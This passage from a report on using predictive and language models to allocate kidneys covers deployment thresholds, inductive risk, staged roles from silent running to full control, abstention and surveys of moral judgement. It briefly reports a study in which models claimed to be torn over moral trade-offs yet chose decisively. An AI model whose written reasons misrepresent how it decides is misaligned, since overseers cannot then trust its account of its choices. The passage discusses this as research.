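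There is some evidence that familiar tests overstate the models' ability. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compared six leading language models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. On standard short stories, the models generally did better than the ordinary people. But when the researchers mixed the morally important facts with irrelevant ones, several models were significantly worse than people at finding them. A kidney survey doesn't test this skill, because it lists the features that matter and omits the rest of the patient's file.

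A model's written reasons do not reliably show how it decides. Harvard Kennedy School's *AI models appear to recognize moral complexity* describes a study in which leading models said they were torn over difficult trade-offs, then made sweeping, decisive choices. General ability does not guarantee good moral reasoning either. Chiu and colleagues' *MoReBench* (2026) found that models' results on mathematics, coding and science tests did not predict how well they reasoned about moral problems.

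Whether a model understands the choices it makes matters less if the task is narrow enough. Earp and colleagues cite the ethicist London for the view that in medicine it is often more important to know that something works than to know why. Clinicians use the Ottawa ankle rules, for example, without requiring them to involve any understanding of pain. A formula that breaks ties between eight types of patient can produce only 28 verdicts. A committee could read them all in an afternoon and approve or reject each one, and the list would be no safer if the formula understood the choices.

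The reply fails when nobody can list the cases in advance. Haas and colleagues argue that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. A language model that reads whole patient files will meet combinations of facts that no test included. Its past verdicts are a good guide to these new cases only if the right considerations produced them. The demand for reasons is therefore partly a demand for better evidence about future verdicts, so even someone who cares only about verdicts has reason to accept it.

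### Judging the robot and judging its programmers

Even a model that perfectly predicted moral judgements about human choices might not predict how people think a machine should be programmed to act. People may think that a doctor should make one choice in an emergency and that a hospital should program a machine to make another. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) tested this with 1,002 American adults and a version of the trolley problem. A runaway mine train will kill the four miners on board unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one person.

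Each participant read one of four versions. In three of them, the decision-maker was a human repairman, an advanced repair robot, or the same robot with an added statement that the company's engineers had programmed it. In the fourth, participants judged what the engineers should program the robot to do.

| Who is judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The train should be diverted |
|---|---|---|
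| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers programming the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the robot about equally. Support for diverting the train was lower when the story mentioned engineers, and the four versions differed significantly on both questions. The clearest contrast was on what should happen, where support was 13 percentage points lower for the engineers than for the robot with no mention of engineers. The 8-point difference between the engineers and the repairman on that question narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058), so the evidence that people hold programmers to a stricter standard than a person at the scene is only suggestive.

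The last two rows are very similar, which complicates Chen and Xie's description of programmers and machines as separate targets of judgement. Asking about the engineers instead of the programmed robot made almost no difference. Most of the shift came from mentioning that engineers had programmed the robot, even when the question was still about what the robot should do.

Chen and Xie suggest that people may object to programming a robot because it turns a tragic exception into a standing rule, which may bother them more than the single act. Or people may object to giving such a decision to a machine at all. In the written comments, 12% of people who read about the programmed robot mainly objected that robots lack moral agency, compared with 8% of those who read about the robot alone. The researchers used a language model to sort the comments, and they treat this analysis as exploratory.

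Most people favoured diverting the train in all four versions, so a model that only followed the majority would make the same choice whichever version supplied its data. On a closer question, the majority could switch sides, for example if 54% of people would have a doctor choose the younger patient but support fell by 8 points when they considered programming a computer to do so. The exact wording matters too. In Chen and Xie's experiment, 89 people said both that the train should be diverted and that diverting it was impermissible. The study covers one country and one far-fetched story, and nobody has shown that the same thing happens with kidney allocation. A hospital could find out fairly cheaply by asking half the participants in its next survey what rule a computer should follow, which is the question it actually faces.

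*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) asks people to choose between whole policies for allocating hearts. Each comparison shows six results, including the transplant rate for socially disadvantaged patients and the average distance travelled. In one example, policy A gains 14 years of life per transplant and policy B gains 11.5, but 90% of waiting patients survive the year under B and 82% under A. Participants can see that helping one group can harm another, which a choice between two patients doesn't show. But they may also accept an 8-point fall in survival more easily than they would if they saw the individual patients who would die.

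### What a rejected patient could say

A patient who is denied a kidney because of the model will want to know why. If the model is a simple formula with the weights from the invented example at the start, the hospital could tell her that her three daily drinks lowered her score as much as nine extra years of life would have raised it. She might reply that her file is wrong about the drinks, or that she has been sober for ten years and the formula has no place to record it. Staff can investigate both complaints. But if she asks why a drink should count for three years of life, the hospital can answer from the fit only that people in a survey chose as if it did. She cannot question those people, and they may not have known that their choices implied this trade-off.

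*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) examines systems that predict something about a person's future, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and use the prediction to decide how to treat that person. Based on a close study of eight such systems, it argues that the usual claims of accuracy, fairness and efficiency do not hold up, and that developers should have to show that a system is not harmful before anyone uses it. It also argues that giving people a real opportunity to contest decisions takes staff and time, which uses up much of the saving that made automation attractive.

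Only part of their case applies here. A kidney model predicts what other people would choose for the patient, not what she will do, and it can be worth having even if it saves no money. Their point about appeals does apply. Suppose a hospital makes 1,000 allocation decisions a year, losing patients appeal a tenth of them, and each appeal takes a panel three hours. The hospital then has to budget for 300 hours of panel work a year as well as for the software, and the panel needs the authority to overturn a weight in the model as well as correct a typing error.

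Somebody also has to be responsible for the decision. The survey participants never agreed to allocate anything. The programmers can say they only fitted the data, and the hospital can say it only followed the public. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* warns that people may mistake an algorithm's confidence for ethical authority. This is especially tempting when they would otherwise have to take responsibility for a refusal themselves.

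The committee behind the American lung score avoided some of this by using fitted weights as only one input to its own rule. A patient who thinks the rule is unfair can demand that the committee defend or change it. The argument for following the rule depends on the committee's authority and reasons, so a rule that predicted the public's choices slightly less well could be just as legitimate.

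## How much evidence is enough for a given use?

A committee with clear authority to allocate kidneys must still decide when it knows enough about a model to use it. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence alone can't settle such a question. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) illustrates the point with two factories, one testing a sample of polio vaccine and the other a sample of roller-skate bearings. Even if the results make both batches equally likely to be sound, it could be reasonable to ship the bearings and throw away the vaccine, because a defective vaccine would do more harm.

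Carl Hempel later gave the name "inductive risk" to the chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Douglas (2000) explains in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that a stricter standard of proof reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and that only a better study reduces both. If a hospital raises the pass mark for kidney models, it will reject more bad models but also more good ones.

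### Could the modellers just report a probability?

Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let each user decide what to do with that probability. The vaccine might be safe enough for pet monkeys but not for children, so no single verdict on the batch suits both the vet and the doctor, and applying the strictest standard to everyone would be wrong for the vet. By the same reasoning, modellers would tell a hospital how likely a kidney model is to work as a tie-breaker, and the hospital would decide whether that was likely enough.

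Rudner had anticipated this, and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 92% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 92%. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept that hypothesis either, but admitted that this was one of the most serious difficulties for the view.

Douglas objects on more practical grounds that scientists make risky judgements long before they report anything. In one study, researchers gave dioxin, a toxic pollutant, to groups of 50 rats. The lowest dose produced no significant rise in cancer. This could mean that small doses are harmless or that 50 rats are too few to reveal a rise of 1%. Countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that didn't. A regulator who receives only a final probability can't tell which assumption went into it.

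Kidney modellers make similar choices when they exclude participants who seem careless or decide which features of a patient to include. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that people who advise policymakers cannot avoid value judgements, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results. Jeffrey's division of labour can still work if the modellers also report their choices and how much different choices would change the probability.

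### A threshold for deployment

The hospital then needs a rule for turning the probability into a decision. Let $p$ be the probability that the model is adequate for a particular use. Let $B$ be the gain from deploying an adequate model and $C$ the loss from deploying an inadequate one, both compared with carrying on as before. Deployment is better on average when

$$pB > (1-p)C, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{C+B}$$

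If the harm is nine times the benefit, the threshold is 0.9. If they are equal, it is 0.5. Net benefit applies the same reasoning to medical treatment. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) calls the medical version one of the most important advances in its field, but adds that few doctors use it because its thresholds often seem implausibly far from actual practice.

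Held-out accuracy differs from $p$ because $p$ depends on the use. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that current methods are about 99.87% accurate on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. That error rate, about one digit in 770, may be fine for sorting letters but far too high for reading drug doses. Likewise, a kidney model with 77% accuracy could be almost certainly adequate for one job and almost certainly inadequate for another.

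A high threshold is also harder to reach than it looks, because adequacy usually depends on several claims. Suppose a model that allocates kidneys by itself is adequate only if four claims are true: the rule behind people's choices is stable, those choices measure moral judgement, the fit holds in new cases, and there is a good reason to follow public opinion. If each claim is 95% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all four are true is only about 81%.

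### What the formula leaves out

The hospital can usually wait and gather more data. Pauker and Kassirer allowed for this in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which derives two thresholds between which the doctor should test before treating.

Suppose a hospital could use a model for five years, gaining 1 point a year if the model is adequate and losing 9 if it is not. A one-year test would pass 90% of adequate models and 20% of inadequate ones. A model that is 92% likely to be adequate is over the 0.9 threshold, and deploying it immediately is worth 5 × (0.92 − 0.08 × 9), or 1.0 point on average. Spending the first year on the test and deploying the model only if it passes is worth 4 × (0.92 × 0.9 − 0.08 × 0.2 × 9), or 2.7 points on average.

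| Probability that the model is adequate | Best choice in this example |
|---|---|
| Below 67% | Keep it out of use, since even a pass would leave it below 90% |
| 67% to 96% | Test it for a year first |
| Above 96% | Deploy it now |

The example assumes that nobody would notice a bad model once it was in use. If the hospital could run the same test on the live model and withdraw it after a year, deploying immediately would be worth 2.9 points, slightly more than waiting. Waiting is therefore most valuable when live use makes the test less reliable, for example because panel members start to follow the model's advice.

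Gradual deployment helps for a similar reason. If one hospital out of 20 uses the model first, it may find a problem and stop before the other 19 adopt it. The smaller scale doesn't change the threshold, because it divides both the harm and the benefit by 20.

The formula also adds gains and losses as if they all fell on the same person. Djulbegovic and colleagues include a factor for how heavily the decision-maker weighs harm against benefit. If a hospital thinks an inadequate kidney model would do four times as much harm as an adequate one would do good, its threshold is 0.8. Patients who stand to lose their place may weigh the same harm twice as heavily, making their threshold 0.89. A model that is 85% likely to be adequate would meet the hospital's threshold but not the patients', and the formula doesn't determine whose weighting should count.

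### Adequate for what?

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues that researchers should judge a model by whether it is adequate for a purpose. They usually know from the start that some of its assumptions are false, so testing whether it is true makes little sense. A model is adequate for a type of use in given circumstances if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve their goal. One success isn't enough, because it may have been luck.

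On this view, a weighted sum may describe poorly how people think about allocating kidneys and still be a good way to break ties. A model that predicts the public's choices perfectly may be inadequate if a tired surgeon reads "53% would choose A" as a clear verdict for A. Kane asks for a separate argument for each use of a test score, which has much the same effect. Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, suggest using adequacy for purpose to bring ethical and social goals into the assessment of science. A hospital could define the purpose as breaking ties without disadvantaging patients whose doctors referred them late. A model that did disadvantage them would then be inadequate, however well it predicted the public's choices.

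The most direct test is to try the model in a sample of the situations where people will use it. When that is too dangerous, researchers test it in similar situations, and the results count for less the more those situations differ from the real ones. Parker also recommends choosing a less demanding purpose when the evidence can't support the original one. Climate models, for example, may be adequate for showing what could happen even if nobody can show that their long-term predictions are accurate to within a stated margin. A kidney model that isn't good enough to choose patients might be good enough to flag decisions for a panel to review.

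Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, objects that adequacy for a purpose can be a poor guide when the people who produce data aren't the people who use them. This is a problem for kidney models because the researchers who ran the surveys couldn't know every use a hospital might later find for the weights. A hospital that uses the weights has to do its own evaluation.

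### Who has to prove what?

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues would make developers show that a predictive system is not harmful before anyone uses it. The case for applying this rule to kidney models is strong. Patients haven't agreed to take part in an experiment, and some losses are permanent. A bad formula can repeat one mistake in every hospital that buys it, while a bad doctor affects only his own patients. Developers also know the most about a model's weaknesses and have the most to gain from keeping quiet about them.

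The most cautious version of this position resembles the minimax rule from statistics, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Jeffrey thought the rule was too pessimistic for general use, but accepted that maximum caution is sometimes wise and thought nobody had worked out when. One plausible case is a permanent loss whose probability nobody can estimate.

Defenders of the model can reply that nobody has shown that the present practice works well either. The selectors at St George's, for example, were discriminating before a program copied their decisions. Demanding proof only for the model protects whatever practice came first, and the delay harms patients. The minimax rule doesn't clearly favour the human panel, because a prejudiced or exhausted panel can also have a terrible worst outcome. On this view, the fair test is whether the model does better than the people it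 would replace or advise.

The defenders are right that the test should be a comparison, but it has to measure more than average error. Suppose a panel gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong, with the errors spread evenly over all types of patient, and a model gets 80 wrong. If all 80 concern the 100 former drinkers on the list, the model cuts total errors by a fifth but raises the error rate for former drinkers from 10% to 80%.

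In a fair comparison, the panel and the model would get the same files, and independent reviewers would judge the answers without knowing which came from the model. The reviewers would count errors separately for each type of patient, look closely at the worst errors, and record how long it took anyone to notice and correct them. If the model will only advise, the comparison should be between a panel with the model and one without it.

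The comparison may still be inconclusive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 8%, reviewers would need about 3,200 decisions from each side, which would take a hospital that makes 1,000 a year more than three years. The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because somebody has to decide what happens in the meantime. The threshold suggests that this burden should depend on the use. Slightly better than even odds may be enough when a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse, but the model should stay out of use until the evidence is strong if a mistake would deprive someone of a kidney and nobody would catch it.

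### One kidney model, four uses

The example below uses the same kidney model in four roles. The losses are invented, and each is a multiple of the benefit an adequate model would bring in that role.

| Use | Cost of an inadequate model | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Tie-breaking | 1 | 0.50 |
| Advice | 3 | 0.75 |
| Full control | 19 | 0.95 |

In silent running, the model scores every real case but decision-makers don't see the scores. The main drawbacks are the staff time it takes and the risk of leaking patients' records, so the hospital needs little evidence to begin. St George's did something similar in 1979 but looked only at how closely the program matched the assessors. Studying the disagreements is more useful. If the model and the panel differ on 250 cases out of 1,000, independent reviewers can judge those 250 without knowing which answer came from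 the model. If they side with the panel on 150 and the model on 100, handing over to the model would have meant 50 more bad decisions. The reviewers should also see some cases on which the model and the panel agreed, because both may be biased in the same way.

A model used as a tie-breaker decides only when the medical criteria rank two patients equally. The alternative may be a lottery, which gives both patients an equal chance, whereas the model favours the same types of patient every time. The hospital therefore needs evidence that informed people prefer the model's choices to a lottery. It also needs a fixed definition of a tie. If staff begin to count patients within five points of each other as tied, the model will decide many more cases without anyone approving the change. A cautious hospital could start with a weighted lottery that gives the patient chosen by the model a 60% chance.

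When the model gives advice, the panel's reaction matters as much as the model's accuracy. Dickerson and colleagues warn that a language model can influence outcomes without making the final decision, by directing attention, standardising the reasons people give or guiding how staff counsel patients. Silent running can't reveal these effects because nobody sees the scores, so the hospital needs an impact trial to measure them. The advice should also show when the public is divided.

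Giving the model full control removes the people who might have caught its mistakes. Suppose the model gives absurd advice in five cases out of 1,000 and the panel rejects it every time. The results would look excellent while the model was only an adviser, but under full control those five patients would miss out on donor kidneys they should have received. Good results in an advisory role are therefore only indirect evidence of how the model would perform with full control. Before giving it that control, the hospital would need strong evidence about rare cases, constant monitoring, and an appeals panel that could act before the kidney went to someone else.

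### Models that may decline to answer

A hospital can also use the model for some pairs of patients and leave the rest to people. *Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models* describes a common arrangement in which software uses the model's answer only if the model's confidence is high enough, and otherwise uses a default or asks a human. It also points out that anyone who compares models by accuracy has chosen how much weight to give errors, often without realising it.

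Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 10 points and sending a pair to the panel carries a penalty of 1, which includes the effect of the panel's own mistakes. The model should then answer only when its chance of being wrong is below one in ten. Suppose also that it is right 95% of the time on 60% of pairs and 60% of the time on the others, and that its stated confidence matches these figures. The average penalty per pair is 1.9 points if the model answers everything, 1.0 if every pair goes to the panel, and 0.7 if only the uncertain pairs do.

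The benefit depends on calibration. If the model is right only 80% of the time on the pairs where its confidence is 95%, the average loss is 1.6 points, and the hospital would do better without it. Sayin and colleagues (2025) found in experiments that simple, well-calibrated models can often be more valuable than complex ones that are hard to calibrate.

A model may also need to decline to choose because people themselves would rather not. In *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020), 60 people had to pick which patient should get a kidney in each of 15 questions, while another 62 could flip a coin instead.

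| Group | Majority's choice | Other patient | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 83% | 17% | |
| Could flip a coin | 62% | 8% | 30% |

If the people who flipped a coin had no preference, forcing them to choose would have split their 30% evenly and given the majority's patient about 77%. The actual figure was 83%, so if the groups were otherwise alike, the undecided leaned towards the majority's patient by about seven to three. Dropping the coin flips also gives the wrong figure, 89%. McElfresh and colleagues report that both differences from the actual figure are statistically significant, though their test on the vote totals probably overstates the certainty because each person cast 15 votes.

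People can lean towards one patient without thinking that patient should be chosen. When two patients were identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other had four, people overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker if they had to choose, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. A model fitted to the forced choices would penalise the fourth drink heavily, and its confidence would be too high to trigger a rule for abstaining when uncertain.

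McElfresh and colleagues therefore model the coin as a third answer. The patients get scores $S_A$ and $S_B$, the coin gets $S_0$, and the chance of flipping is

$$P(\text{flip}) = \frac{e^{S_0}}{e^{S_0}+e^{S_A}+e^{S_B}}$$

Different definitions of the scores represent different reasons for indecision. In the simplest version, people flip when the patients seem too similar. $S_A$ is the value of A's claim minus the value of B's, $S_B$ is the reverse, and $S_0$ is a fixed number for each person. If $S_0$ is 1, the person flips 58% of the time when the claims are equal and 27% of the time when they are two points apart. In other versions, people flip when both patients have strong claims, when neither does, or when each patient is better in some respect.

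The researchers fitted these models to half the answers from each of 106 people who had used the coin at least once in 40 questions. The "too similar" model fitted best for 29 people, the "both have strong claims" model for 22, and a standard logistic formula for only five. A neural network fitted best for 30 people but typically did slightly worse than random guessing on the held-out answers. The simpler models differed little. On held-out answers, the two leading indecision models typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of about 43%, compared with 41% for the logistic formula and 33% for guessing. Twenty answers are too few to establish why a particular person flips the coin.

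People's reasons for choosing a coin flip matter to a hospital that has to decide what to do when the model declines to choose. People who find two patients equally deserving may be content with a lottery. Those who flip because they lack information would want someone to look up the missing facts, and those who don't want the responsibility may prefer that a panel decide. A survey could ask everyone who picks the coin which of these reasons they had, which would take one more click.
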